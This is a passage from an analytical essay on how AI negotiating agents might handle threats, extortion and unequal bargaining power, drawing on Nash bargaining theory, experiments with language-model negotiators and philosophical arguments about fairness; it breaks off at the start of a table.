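Each party picks its threat knowing that the other is doing the same and that the Nash solution will then determine their agreement. Because they reach an agreement, neither has to carry out its threat. Kalai and Kalai point out that the equilibrium payoffs of this threat game are unique, so a designer doesn't have to choose between several equilibria.

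The model depends on players being able to commit to their threats. *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994) describes cooperative games as ones in which players can make enforceable agreements and irrevocable threats. If talks failed, A would rather use its rented computer for work worth 40 than attack B and keep only 30, so B would have little reason to believe a threat that A could take back. People often find it hard to bind themselves in this way, but it may be easier for a software agent, because its developer can write the threat into the code and let the other side read it.

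### What a threat is worth

The possible agreements still satisfy uA + 2uB = 100. Matching the disagreement point takes dA hours for A and 2dB hours for B, which leaves 100 − dA − 2dB hours to share. The Nash solution splits these hours equally, so A's payoff is

dA + (100 − dA − 2dB)/2 = 50 + (dA − 2dB)/2.

A gets 50 + (40 − 10)/2 = 65 hours with the ordinary fallbacks and 50 + (30 + 30)/2 = 80 hours with the threat. That leaves B with 20 hours, which are worth 10 to it. The threat moves 15 hours from B to A without A attacking anything.

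Suppose that carrying out a threat would lower A's utility by c and B's by h. Making the threat then changes A's payoff by (2h − c)/2, so it benefits A if 2h exceeds c. Here 2h is 40 and c is 10. The factor of two appears because B needs two machine hours for each unit of utility. Measured in machine hours, the threat benefits A if carrying it out would hurt B more than A.

This condition is easy to meet. Even if the attack used up almost all of A's rented time and left A with a fallback of 1, the threat would raise A's payoff from 65 to 65.5.

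Without commitment, a threat that would harm the threatener this much would be hard to believe. *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* proposes a "threat ratio", the harm to the target divided by the harm to the threatener. In its example, Alice can press a button that destroys $10,000 of Bob's money and $500 of her own, a ratio of 20. If the button destroyed $10,000 of Alice's money too, the ratio would be 1 and her threat wouldn't be credible. The ratio for A's attack is 2 in the owners' own units and 4 in machine hours. An agent that faces a real threat should consider this ratio, but Nash's model doesn't test whether threats are credible because it assumes that A can't back out.

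The other solutions respond to the threat as follows.

| Solution | Utilities (A, B) with fallbacks of (40, 5) | Utilities (A, B) with A's threat, (30, −15) |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | (65, 17.5) | (80, 10) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | (65, 17.5) | (71.2, 14.4) |
| Egalitarian | (56.7, 21.7) | (63.3, 18.3) |
| Utilitarian | (100, 0) | (100, 0) |

A gains less from the threat under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution than under the Nash solution because A can't get more than the whole machine, however badly B would fare without a deal. The threat raises A's largest possible gain from 50 to 70, while B's doubles from 25 to 50. If A could threaten to lower B's payoff to −35 without lowering its own any further, the Nash solution would give A all 100 hours, but the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would still give B about 23.

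Under the egalitarian solution, a threat benefits the side making it if carrying it out would harm the other side more, with each owner's loss measured in that owner's own units. The result therefore depends on how the designer has made those units comparable. Neither threats nor fallbacks affect the utilitarian solution.

### When both sides make threats

B may also have a threat. Suppose B stores some of A's data and could delete it, which would reduce A's payoff by 20 and B's by 5. If both owners commit to their threats, the disagreement point becomes (10, −20). The Nash solution then gives A 75 and B 12.5, so B recovers a third of what it lost to A's threat.

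A wants to maximize dA − 2dB and B wants to minimize it, so their interests in choosing threats are completely opposed, even though both want an agreement. This is why, as Kuhn and colleagues note, the best threats have maximin and minimax properties. Each owner chooses the threat that does best against the other's most damaging reply. In this example, each owner does better by threatening, whatever the other does.

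If the agents then fail to agree because of a software fault, A gets 10 instead of 40, and B gets −20 instead of 5.

In Nash's model, threats move the starting point, but who would win a fight has no further effect on how the parties share what is left. In *Endogenous bargaining power*, Esteban and Sákovics argue that the prospect of a fight should affect the rest of the division as well. In their example, two siblings inherit ten euros. A legal dispute would waste seven of them and leave two euros for the sibling with the stronger lawyer and one for the other. Both siblings can safely agree on those amounts first. A fight over the remaining seven euros would again give the stronger sibling twice as much as the other, so they make another partial agreement, and so on. They end up with 6.67 and 3.33 euros, whereas the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions would give them 5.50 and 4.50.

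This may well be a better prediction of what hostile siblings would settle for. But if AI agents used it as a rule, being good at fighting would become even more valuable.

### The coco value

If the parties can pay each other, a designer can use a solution that takes threats into account, which Kalai and Kalai call the coco value (short for "cooperative-competitive"). They illustrate it with two hot-dog vendors who each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. The first vendor earns $3 per customer and the second earns $1. If they choose the same place, they share its customers equally. Each cell gives the first vendor's profit and then the second's.

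| | Second vendor at airport | Second vendor at beach |
|---|---|---|
| First vendor at airport | 120, 40 | 240, 200 |
| First vendor at beach | 600, 80 | 300, 100 |

Each vendor does better at the beach whatever the other does, so without an agreement both go there and earn $400 in total. They would earn $680 in total if the second vendor went to the airport.

To find the coco value, an agent splits the game into two parts:

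1. In the cooperative part, both vendors receive the average of their two profits. They choose the cell with the highest average, which is $340 each.
2. In the competitive part, the first vendor receives half the difference between their profits, and the second vendor loses the same amount. The first vendor tries to make this figure large and the second tries to make it small. Both go to the beach, where half the difference is $100.
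3. The agent adds the two results. The first vendor gets 340 + 100 = $440 and the second gets 340 − 100 = $240.

In practice, the first vendor earns $600 at the beach and pays $160 to the second, who earns $80 at the airport.

When the parties can pay each other in money, a threat improves a party's terms if it would hurt the other side more than it hurts the threatener. The competitive part measures this difference in harm. Here the best threat is to go to the beach, which both vendors would have done anyway.

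The coco value is practical for software because it gives a single answer that an agent can calculate efficiently, even when each side has many possible actions. Kalai and Kalai also show that, with side payments, the solutions of Nash, Howard Raiffa and Reinhard Selten give the same result.

One of the five axioms behind the coco value should worry a designer, though. It requires that a party never loses by gaining an extra strategy. Kalai and Kalai argue that an arbiter should reward people for revealing more options, or at least not punish them. That makes sense if the option is a new place to sell hot dogs, but the axiom also lets a party profit from a new threat. Suppose the second vendor discovers how to close both sites for the day, so that nobody earns anything. By threatening to do so, she can reduce the difference in profits to zero. The coco value then becomes $340 each, so she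 gains $100 even though she would never want to carry out the threat.

Payments can also change who benefits when both sides have threats. If A and B measured their utilities in pounds and could pay each other, A would use the whole machine and earn £100. If they bargained from the ordinary fallbacks, A would keep £67.50 and pay B the rest. A would keep £72.50 if only A could make a threat, but £65 if both could, which is less than if neither could.

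The coco value requires binding agreements, side payments and parties who care only about average monetary results. It is also hard to extend to more than two parties. It would suit two large firms with a payment system better than a small bakery that can't afford a bad year.

### A threat that makes trade possible

So far, the threats have only changed how the parties divide the gains. A threat can also make an agreement possible, as Melkonyan and colleagues show with their Gas Station game.

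A motorist stops at an isolated petrol station. The attendant decides whether to fill her tank, she decides whether to pay, and he then decides whether to fight her. The fuel costs him 4 and is worth 8 to her, the price is 6, and a fight would leave each of them worse off by 10.

If the seller fills the motorist's tank and she pays, they each gain 2. If she drives off without paying, she gains 8 and he loses 4. If he fights her for the money, she ends up with −2 and he ends up with −14. Fighting would leave him worse off than letting her go, so a motorist who expects him to follow his interests will refuse to pay. He expects this and doesn't sell her any fuel, so they both get nothing.

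Now suppose he is committed to fighting with probability π if a motorist doesn't pay. Refusing then gives her 8 − 10π on average, while paying gives her 2, so paying is rational if π is at least 0.6. Melkonyan and colleagues show that trade backed by this threat is a virtual bargaining equilibrium, provided the parties don't renegotiate along the way.

Melkonyan and colleagues assume the price of 6, so the even split of the gains isn't a result of their model. Any price p between 4 and 8 would leave both parties better off, and the threat would support it if the chance of a fight were at least p/10. The Nash solution also gives a price of 6 if the baseline is no trade, since that price maximises (8 − p)(p − 4), but the game doesn't include bargaining over the price.

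The same threat can also support extortion, because the motorist in this game cannot refuse the fuel. If the attendant filled her tank unasked and demanded 9 for fuel worth 8 to her, she would still do better to pay if the chance of a fight was at least 0.9.

The threatened punishment can be nonviolent. Melkonyan and colleagues suggest that a cheated customer might post a bad review even though it takes some effort. The prospect of a sufficiently damaging review can sustain honest trade in the same way. They also apply the idea to a hostage-taker and the police, who may tacitly understand that neither will make a move. This is plausible as psychology, but it means an agreement can meet the formal test for a virtual bargain while depending on a threat that nobody should make.

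### What happens when people have a destructive option

Experiments partly show whether threats work as well as Nash's model implies. Heinicke, Mill and Orzen (2024), in *Bargaining Under the Threat of a Nuclear Option*, had pairs of people negotiate over 100 tokens by exchanging offers. In some treatments, if the negotiation failed, one of them could do enormous damage to the other's payoff and serious damage to their own. Each pair met only once, so a selfish player had no reason to use this option, and a partner who expected selfishness could ignore it.

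The partners of people who held the option earned considerably less than in negotiations without it. But the holders didn't generally earn more, partly because they sometimes used the option. It also led to more agreements, mainly in cases where the two would have had more in total by walking away. These effects were stronger when the holder first had to activate the option, which the partner could see. Holders did benefit when they activated it against particularly tough negotiators.

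In this experiment, a destructive option mostly made the pair poorer. The players couldn't commit themselves in advance, so the experiment doesn't test Nash's model directly. But it is still evidence against assuming that whoever has the better threat will get the better deal, especially if an agent is supposed to predict what two human owners would agree to.

### The designer's dilemma

If agents let threats count, owners have a reason to prepare them. A gains 15 hours just by being able to attack B, so spending almost that much to acquire the ability would be worthwhile. B would then have a reason to acquire its own threat, and neither owner's spending would produce anything useful.

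Virtual bargaining makes this worse, because B's agent gives up the 15 hours as soon as it notices that A could attack, even if A's owner would be appalled at the idea.

But an agent that ignores threats may suffer when someone carries one out. If B's agent insists on the ordinary agreement and A attacks, B gets −15 instead of the 10 it would have got by giving in.

### Refusing to give in

The usual argument for refusing is that it removes the reason to make threats. If A predicts that B's agent will never give in, A has nothing to gain from threatening it. This should work particularly well for AI agents if they can inspect each other's code.

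However, *Factors of extortion scenarios* warns that refusal isn't obviously the solution, even when the agents can simulate each other perfectly. A could build an agent that carries out its threats regardless of the response, and if B predicted this, B would do better to give in. The result may depend on which side commits first or which is easier to predict. If both commit without knowing the other's choice, A attacks and they end up at (30, −15), which is worse for both than the ordinary agreement.

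Suppose that when B refuses, A attacks with probability q and otherwise settles for the ordinary agreement, which is worth 17.5 to B. B's average payoff from refusing is then 17.5 − 32.5q. Giving in gets B 10, so refusing is better on average if q is below about 0.23.

If B's agent has many similar dealings and a reputation for refusing, the same figure applies to them as a group: refusing every time is better than always giving in as long as fewer than about 23 per cent of the dealings end in an attack. The agent's reputation should help keep that share low, and becoming known for giving in would invite more threats. The argument is weaker for an owner who has only one such dealing or couldn't survive a single attack.

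The size of the demand also matters. In the example with Alice and Bob, Bob might reasonably pay $10 to protect his $10,000, but paying $9,000 would be almost as bad as losing everything. An agent that never pays will sometimes refuse a small payment that would have prevented a large loss, but one that always pays small demands will probably receive a lot of them.

An agent that refuses to give in to threats also needs to define what counts as one. If A says it will rent another computer unless it gets 65 hours, it is only describing its fallback. An agent that treated this as extortion would turn down good agreements.

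### Leaving hostile actions out

A designer can instead exclude hostile actions from the disagreement point. The disagreement point then stays at (40, 5), or at whichever non-hostile baseline the designer prefers, and A's ability to attack gains it nothing in the imagined negotiation.

As with guaranteed minimums, the agent can count only what a party might do for ordinary business reasons. A would rent the other computer anyway, but it wouldn't give up a quarter of the rented time's value to attack B. This test works badly if the parties are competitors, because A might want to knock out B's system to win its customers, whether or not they were negotiating. So the designer also needs to rule out unlawful actions such as sabotage.

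Using the fallbacks as floors instead of baselines gives some protection against threats, even without a definition of hostility. If the Nash solution measures gains from (0, 0), the agreement stays at (50, 25) with or without A's threat. But a threat can still work by removing a floor that had raised B's payoff. If B had an outside offer worth 30, A would have to match it and accept 40. By threatening to wreck that offer, A could get 50 again.

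A stricter rule counts only self-protective actions, which limit a party's own losses. B could move its work elsewhere, change its passwords or ask for payment in advance, but it couldn't delete A's data in revenge. This prevents arms races, but it would also stop the attendant from threatening a fight, and without that threat the trade wouldn't happen. The attendant could ask for the money first, but then the motorist would have to trust him to provide the fuel. Taking turns in small exchanges, as the vans do each day, would help, but not every deal can be split up so easily.

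A better compromise for most agents is to let penalties enforce an agreement but not influence its terms. The agents first settle the terms from a non-hostile baseline. They then add a penalty for breaking the agreement, just large enough to make cheating unprofitable. In the petrol station example, the expected penalty has to be at least 6, the price of the fuel. A guaranteed fine of 6 would deter cheating as well as a 60 per cent chance of a fight that leaves the motorist 10 worse off, and would be much less wasteful.

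The attendant loses nothing by leaving fights out of the negotiation over the price. If failure to agree on a price led to a fight, both baselines would fall by 10, and the Nash solution would still set the price at 6. He needs the threat only to make sure she pays.

Both agents have to follow the same rule. If A's agent counts threats and B's doesn't, A's agent expects 80 hours and B's expects 35, which together are more than the machine can provide.

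The designer should also distinguish threats that an agent imagines from threats that somebody actually makes. Leaving out imagined threats does little harm, because the other owner may not intend to carry them out. A real threat requires judging how credible it is and how much loss the owner can bear. If the bakery does start parking across the florist's loading bay, her agent should stop sharing the van and tell her what has happened. She can then decide whether to give in, call the council, or do neither and accept the risk.

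## Deciding whether the owners' unequal power should count

The owners can have unequal power even when threats are left out of the negotiation. In the machine example, A can still rent time elsewhere, and if that fallback is used as the baseline, it alone gets A 65 of the 100 hours. A may also be better able to wait, less afraid of losing the deal, better informed, or represented by a more capable AI agent. Some of these advantages would probably get A better terms in a real negotiation. The designer has to decide which of them should affect the imagined negotiation.

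### Where each kind of power enters

If the designer uses A's fallback as the baseline, a better fallback raises A's disagreement point. A then gets another 5 hours for every 10 units it adds to the fallback, even if A never uses it.

The set of agreements and the disagreement point don't include how patient the parties are. Patience matters in the economist Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model of haggling, where two parties, A and B, take turns proposing how to divide a gain worth 1. Each round of delay multiplies the gain's value by a discount factor, which is δA for A and δB for B. A more patient party has a higher discount factor.

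A rational proposer offers the other side exactly what it could get by waiting a round and making its own proposal, discounted for the delay. If A keeps x when it proposes and B keeps y when it does, then 1 − x = δB·y and 1 − y = δA·x, so x = (1 − δB)/(1 − δAδB). With discount factors δA = 0.9 and δB = 0.7, A gets 81 per cent if it proposes first and 73 per cent if B does. As the rounds get shorter, the advantage of going first disappears and the split depends only on how fast each party loses value by waiting, so if B loses value four times as fast as A, A gets four fifths of the gain.

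An imagined negotiation takes no time, so neither owner has to wait, and A's patience gets it nothing unless the designer adds it deliberately.

Fear of risk affects the bargain through the shape of the utility curve. We saw that a cautious B could lose a third of its hours this way, and that a designer can prevent this by leaving attitudes to risk out of the utility figures.

Information affects the bargain through the agents' estimates. If B's agent believes that A's fallback is 60 when it is really 40, it will calculate that A should get 75 hours instead of 65. If A is better informed, A has no reason to correct the mistake.

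Virtual bargaining reduces the advantage of having a more capable AI agent, because the formula doesn't include the agents' capability. Nash assumed equally skilled bargainers in 1950, and in 1953 he dismissed bargaining ability among fully rational people as "skill in duping the other fellow". If two agents run the same calculation on the same figures, the cleverer one can't get better terms by arguing well. It still has some advantage because it can influence the figures, for example by finding its owner a better fallback, documenting that fallback more convincingly, or thinking of agreements that suit its owner.

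### Bargaining weights

A designer who wants to account for a kind of power that the formula leaves out can use a bargaining weight. If A has weight α and B has weight 1 − α, the agent maximises (uA − dA)^α × (uB − dB)^(1−α). With α = 0.5 this is the ordinary Nash solution.

In the machine example, A gets the hours it needs to match its fallback, plus a fraction α of the hours left after both owners have matched their fallbacks. With fallbacks of (40, 5), 50 hours are left. If α is 0.8, A gets 40 of them, so the agreement is (80, 10).

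A's threat to attack B's system led to the same agreement. So would several other assumptions:

| Why A gets more | Disagreement point | A's weight | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A threatens to attack B | (30, −15) | 0.5 | (80, 10) |
| A has a much better fallback | (70, 5) | 0.5 | (80, 10) |
| B loses value four times as fast from delay | (40, 5) | 0.8 | (80, 10) |
| A is a group of four firms with a seat each | (40, 5) | 0.8 | (80, 10) |

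The first of these looks like extortion, while the last might well be fair. (If the four firms share A's gain equally, giving each of them a factor in the Nash product raises A's gain to the fourth power, which is equivalent to giving A a weight of 0.8.) An assessor who sees only that A got 80 hours can't tell which one happened.

Changing the machine's hours would reveal A's weight. If the machine had 10 more hours, A would get 8 of them with a weight of 0.8 but only 5 with equal weights. This would not reveal the reason for the weight, so a specification that uses unequal weights should state what they represent.

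A weight can also count strength that the disagreement point already reflects. Esteban and Sákovics point out that standard theory does not link the power that fixes the disagreement point to the power that divides the gains. In their theory, both come from the parties' strength in a conflict. When the frontier is straight and a fight always leaves each party a fixed proportion of whatever is at stake, the theory's solution is a weighted Nash solution, with weights in the ratio of what each party would salvage.

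Suppose A and B would be left with 40 and 10 hours if they fought over the machine. That four-to-one ratio again gives a weight of 0.8. Esteban and Sákovics would call this consistency, and it may correctly predict what two hostile owners would do. But A's actual fallback is a rented computer, which has nothing to do with who would win a fight over the shared one. The rental already gets A 15 extra hours as a baseline, and nothing in the example justifies another 15.

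### How much a better agent is worth

When agents actually negotiate, the choice of model affects what their owners get. In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic gave 69 employees $100 each and had its Claude models buy and sell the employees' belongings for them, without consulting them during the bargaining. It ran the market four times. In two of the runs, it randomly assigned each employee's agent either Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

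For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These are large differences, since the median price was $12. Employees with Opus also completed about two more deals each. Anthropic acknowledges that the price effects could be overstated if Opus was better at finding promising deals, although finding better deals would also help its owner.

The employees with the weaker agent mostly didn't notice the disadvantage. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, the average rating was 4.06 for Haiku's deals and 4.05 for Opus's. Of the 28 employees who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in another, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to prices, so owners probably couldn't have used such instructions to make up for a weaker model. But these were volunteers trading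 with colleagues, and a commercial market could be much rougher.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, compared models that differed more widely in capability. Their agents negotiated over electronics, vehicles and property, using real retail prices and estimated wholesale costs. Compared with negotiations in which the capable model DeepSeek-R1 acted for both sides, giving the buyer a weaker model raised the price by 1 to 2 per cent, while giving the seller a weaker model lowered it by 7 to 14 per cent. These figures come from the 39 negotiations that every pairing completed. The average price was about $1.4 million, so the figures mostly reflect expensive property.

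Zhu and colleagues describe the lower price as a 7 to 14 per cent fall in the seller's earnings. The seller has to cover its costs out of that price, so its profit must have fallen by a larger percentage. The researchers also found that buyers' agents were less persistent when they had bigger budgets. The average discount was nearly 9 percentage points smaller with the most generous budgets than with the tightest. A rich owner could therefore pay more than a poor one for the same product, simply because the rich owner's agent was given a bigger budget.

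A third experiment separates the kinds of power more clearly. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between language models over supply contracts. The agents had to agree on a quantity and a payment. Only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low, but both agents knew both discount factors.

When two OpenAI models bargained, the more capable one got the larger share of the gains in either role. GPT-5.2 kept about 65 per cent when it sold to the smaller GPT-5-mini, and made an average profit of $931. When they swapped roles, GPT-5-mini kept about 48 per cent and made an average profit of $680.

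Among models from different companies, capability was a poor predictor of bargaining results. Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27 per cent of the gains as a seller against the flagships of OpenAI and Google. When it negotiated with a copy of itself, the buyer took 91 per cent. Liang and Xu suggest that the model makes passive offers as a seller, but they can't say what in its training caused this. An owner could choose a highly capable agent and still get poor terms because of how it bargains.

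Patience had a bigger effect than either the model's capability or the company that made it. When models negotiated with copies of themselves, buyers got 71 per cent of the gains if they were much more patient than the seller and 40 per cent if they were much less patient. Equilibrium theory predicts about 91 and 13 per cent, so the models divided the gains more equally than the theory predicts. Liang and Xu report that patience accounts for 90 per cent of the explained variation in the buyers' shares, but the four factors in the calculation explained only about 15 per cent of all the variation, and the company that made the model wasn't one of them.

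In the experiment, patience was a number in the prompt, and an owner can tell its agent to bargain as though it loses almost nothing by waiting, even if that is false. When delay caused moderate losses, seven of the nine models did better as sellers if their owners overstated their patience. But when the losses were small, five of the nine did better as buyers if their owners understated it. A bargaining weight based on declared patience would therefore partly reward whoever chose the most advantageous number.

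Other kinds of power had little effect. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) varied how good each side's fallback was and how much time pressure it faced, but most models ignored these differences. Sellers in a weak position still opened at very high prices, and models tended to concede more when they were in the stronger position. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told agents what the other side wanted. The agents understood the information but didn't reliably use it to get better deals, and the opening offers largely determined the terms.

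*TERMS-Bench* (2026) found that the choice of agent explained two to eight times as much variation as the type of opponent. Agents that settled faster also tended to concede more. Doubao 2.0 Pro settled in about two rounds and scored 0.55 on the benchmark's measure of surplus, while Claude Opus 4.6 took more than four rounds and scored at least 0.75.

Newer models have replaced most of these, so the exact percentages are out of date. Still, a designer shouldn't assume that a language model simulating the owners' negotiation will reflect their real power. The result could easily depend more on the model's tendencies and on who made the first offer than on who had the better fallback.

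### The case for counting power

An owner won't use an agent that leaves it worse off than it would be without one. With (0, 0) as the disagreement point, the egalitarian solution gives A 33.3, but A could get 40 from a rented computer. An agent that agreed to 33.3 would leave A about 6.7 worse off every time it cooperated. A would soon switch the agent off, and then B would get nothing from the shared machine either.

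An agreement also won't last if a powerful party can profit by abandoning it. The economist Ken Binmore makes this central to his theory of fairness in *Natural Justice* (2005). Nobody outside a society can enforce its social contract, so the contract has to be an equilibrium, which nobody can gain by breaking alone. Binmore thinks that norms of fairness evolved to help people choose quickly among the many possible equilibria. He also expects power to reshape the standards by which people compare their gains over time, until what they call fair is much the same as what they would have got by hard bargaining. On this view, a norm of 50 hours each might last only until A's owner noticed that another company's agent could get the owner 65.

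Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* offers a moral argument for using fallbacks as the baseline. It argues that the purpose of cooperation is to let people do better than they could separately, so the natural way to measure their gains is from what they could get separately. The others have no claim to what a person could have had without them, because cooperation didn't produce it. Gauthier's bargainers then make equal relative concessions, which with two parties amounts to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. With fallbacks of (40, 5), this gives A 65 hours, provided that A didn't get its fallback at B's expense.

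He doesn't think skill should earn anything more. His bargainers are equally rational, and none expects the others to make a concession that it would refuse in their place. So even his theory, which bases morality on bargaining, doesn't support giving a weight of 0.8 to whoever has the better AI agent.

The agent also owes its owner loyalty. A pays for its agent, gives it confidential information and relies on it, much as a client relies on a lawyer. We'd think badly of a lawyer who quietly gave up part of a client's claim because the other side was poorer. A can tell its agent to be generous, but it seems wrong for the agent to give up A's hours on its own initiative.

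### The case against

The owners in a virtual bargain never had the chance to refuse, so the only justification for the terms is that they would have agreed to them. That justification fails if they would have agreed only because one of them was desperate.

Suppose the florist is close to bankruptcy, so that running her own van is now worth only 2 to her, while the bakery's van is still worth 6 to the bakery. With (6, 2) as the disagreement point, the Nash solution gives (10, 6), so she drives every day. When both fallbacks were 6, they took turns and got 8 each. She would probably accept the new terms, since 6 is better than 2. But only her finances have changed, and the bakery gains 2 from her trouble without doing anything.

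John Rawls objected to this kind of reasoning in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he wrote that "to each according to his threat advantage" is not a conception of justice. One of his targets was an example by the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite, who had used bargaining theory to divide the evenings between two musicians with adjoining rooms. Matthew, a trumpeter, would rather they both play at once than neither play, while Luke, a pianist, prefers silence to both playing. This gives Matthew the stronger threat, and Braithwaite allotted him 26 evenings for every 17 of Luke's.

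Matthew does not seem to deserve extra evenings just because noise bothers him less. Rawls thinks it is a mistake to take the parties' actual situation as the starting point without asking whether it is morally acceptable. He instead has people choose principles without knowing what position they will occupy, so that nobody can use a strong position as leverage.

Brian Barry begins *Theories of Justice* (1989) with the same two musicians. He distinguishes justice as mutual advantage, where fair terms make everyone better off than they would be without an agreement, from justice as impartiality, where fair terms are those that people could accept without relying on superior bargaining power. Barry objects that the first tradition, which includes Gauthier, offers least to the people who most need justice, because someone with nothing to offer and no power to disrupt gets nothing from the bargain.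 An agent that strictly followed the mutual advantage view would have no reason to consider such a person.

Scanlon's test of reasonable rejection leads in a similar direction, though less directly. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues explain that objections must be generic, meaning they appeal to how a principle would affect anyone in a certain position. A's owner therefore can't reject a principle just because A is strong this year. The agent has to compare the complaint that anyone with a good fallback could make with the complaint that anyone with a poor one could make.

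If fallbacks are only floors, the strong party in our example gets 50 instead of 65, but still does better than its fallback of 40. If they are baselines, the weak party gets 17.5 instead of 25 because its alternatives are bad. The weak party's complaint seems stronger when it isn't responsible for its position. This is less clear if the strong party spent years building up its fallback while the weak party spent its money on something else, and Scanlon's test doesn't provide numbers for comparing their complaints.

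Another objection to the argument from loyalty is specific to AI. In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling argue that aligning an AI system with its user's intentions is not enough, because the system's actions also affect other people. They think AI systems should follow principles that come out of a fair process and can be justified to everyone affected. On this view, B has a claim to fair treatment by A's agent even though B doesn't pay for the agent.

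### What the two sides can say to each other

The first two arguments for counting power show at most that each owner, and sometimes each group of owners, needs a floor to keep the agreement stable. They don't justify using power to set a baseline or a bargaining weight. If A must do better than it would alone, the agent needs a floor of 40, but that doesn't mean A should get 65. At 50, A still has no reason to leave and rent the other computer.

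Binmore could answer that A can stay and insist on better terms, using a different agent if necessary. This is a serious problem when nobody can make A follow the common rule. But his argument is about societies without an outside enforcer, whereas a platform that hosts the agents can require a particular rule as a condition of use. How far power has to count therefore depends partly on whether such a platform exists and whether powerful owners need it.

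Those who would count unequal power have a good reply to Rawls. He meant his principles for the basic institutions of a society, not for every purchase. If taxes, welfare and contract law keep the background fair, two firms can reasonably bargain for their own advantage within it. A rule that shifts hours from A to B also redistributes badly, because the owner with the better fallback may not be the richer one. If a struggling florist has a good offer from the butcher, counting her fallback as a baseline helps her.

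This reply depends on the background being fair, and for AI agents much of that background doesn't exist yet. Anthropic concludes from its experiment that there are no policy and legal frameworks for models that transact on people's behalf. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) add in *Agentic Inequality* that existing law deals poorly with harm that builds up through many small disadvantages without any single clear wrong. A two-dollar loss on a second-hand book is too small to sue over, but an owner with a weaker agent might lose a similar amount on every purchase.

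The hardest argument to answer is that an agent should be loyal to its owner. We accept lawyers who take one side partly because the other side has a lawyer too, and this arrangement works best when the lawyers are roughly evenly matched. The experiments suggest that AI agents often won't be evenly matched, and that the owners who lose out may not notice. Sharp and colleagues point out that societies already tolerate large differences in access to legal and financial advice. They leave open whether AI agents need a stricter standard because one owner can run so many of them at once.

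A loyal agent can also follow a fair rule if its owner accepted the rule beforehand. The owner might have good reason to accept one, since it doesn't know whether it will be the stronger party in the next deal. That reason is weak for a very large company that is nearly always the stronger party. Such a company would probably accept the rule only if it were required to or were offered something in return.

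### Compromises and who pays for them

The simplest compromise is to use fallbacks only as floors and give the owners equal weights. *PieArena* (2026), a benchmark for negotiating agents, treats fallbacks similarly, defining an outcome as mutually beneficial only if it is strictly better for each party than that party's best alternative. In our example, the owners get 50 hours each, and the florist and the bakery keep taking turns if their baseline predates the florist's difficulties.

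The disadvantage falls on the stronger owner, A. Giving each owner as much as their fallback takes 50 of the machine's hours, and of the 50 hours that cooperation adds, A gets 10 and B gets 40. A could fairly call this a subsidy. Everyone also loses if strong owners decide that the gain is too small to justify taking part.

Floors have a practical advantage for owners with weaker agents. In the experiment by Liang and Xu, the oldest and smallest models accepted contracts that lost one side money in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 per cent for mid-range models and none for the flagships. Both agents had instructions not to accept such contracts. A separate program that checks each deal against the floors would catch nearly all such mistakes at very little cost.

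A second compromise uses the real fallbacks as the baseline but keeps the weights equal. It gives A 65 hours, which Gauthier would regard as fair, and rules out any extra reward for patience or a better agent. The owner with poor alternatives gets less, as the florist does when she ends up driving every day. This compromise also gives both owners a reason to spend money on fallbacks they don't intend to use. A would gain 5 hours by improving its fallback by 10, so it might rent a second computer just to increase its share.

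Correcting for unjust advantages removes part of the objection to using real fallbacks. When A owed half of its fallback to keeping B's server, the correction lowered A's share from 65 hours to 45. In a clear case like that one, the wrongdoer gives up the hours. In an unclear case, both owners pay for the investigation, and an innocent firm that has since bought A might have to give up hours for something it didn't do. The correction also deals only with wrongs. The florist's difficulties may be nobody's fault, and then Gauthier would let them count but Rawls would not.

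A law or a platform's rules can also limit how far power shapes the terms, whatever the agents calculate. A rule might require that each side get at least a third of the hours that cooperation adds. If an agent used a weight of 0.8, B would get 16.7 of those 50 hours instead of 10, and A would get 33.3 instead of 40.

A fixed minimum is riskier because it can hurt the party it is meant to protect. Suppose a rule guarantees B at least 40 hours and A's fallback rises to 65. A can get at most 60 from the shared machine, so it leaves, and B gets a utility of only 5 from its old machine. Without the rule, and with the fallbacks as the baseline, B would have got 22.5 hours, for a utility of 11.25.

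Other proposals would limit the inequality between the agents instead of the terms they agree on. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions two: a baseline service for everyone, and credentials that let an agent deal only with others of similar capability. Credentials would protect people with weak agents from being outmanoeuvred, but might cut them off from the best trading partners. The paper leaves open whether inequality between agents is worse than the inequalities we already have, since agents could also help people stand up to powerful online platforms.

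Sharp and colleagues discuss a guaranteed minimum under the name "universal basic agency". Under this idea, access to a good enough agent counts as what Rawls called a primary good, something people need whatever their aims. Taxpayers would presumably pay for it. A single public provider could leave everyone dependent on it and weaken competition, and caps on the most powerful agents might slow useful innovation.

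With virtual bargaining, the platform can reduce a better agent's advantage more cheaply by running the calculation itself, using the same program for both owners, so that the agents only supply the figures. An owner who paid for a better negotiator would lose most of the benefit it had paid for, and both owners would have to trust the platform. The owner with the weaker agent would still need help finding its best fallback and presenting evidence for it.

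Floors with equal weights seem the best default for agents whose owners are strangers. They satisfy the arguments about participation and stability without penalizing anyone for being in difficulty. Unequal weights are appropriate when they reflect something the owners would openly defend, such as the number of firms on each side.

The default is least convincing when an owner has paid for its independence. If A bought a second computer to avoid relying on anyone, A gets the same 50 hours as if it had saved the money, and B benefits from a machine that A no longer needs as much. A designer could count such an investment in the baseline, but would then have to distinguish fallbacks that owners built for their own use from those they acquired to gain bargaining power.

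## Making two agents arrive at the same agreement

In virtual bargaining, each agent calculates the agreement separately and acts on its own result. Even if both agents are fair and competent, they can calculate different agreements and together book more hours than their shared machine has.

Suppose A's agent uses the Nash solution with the fallbacks of (40, 5) as the baseline and books 65 hours. B's agent also uses the Nash solution, but it measures gains from (0, 0) and books 50. They have claimed 115 of the 100 hours. Other mismatches give different totals:

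| A's agent uses | B's agent uses | A claims | B claims | Total |
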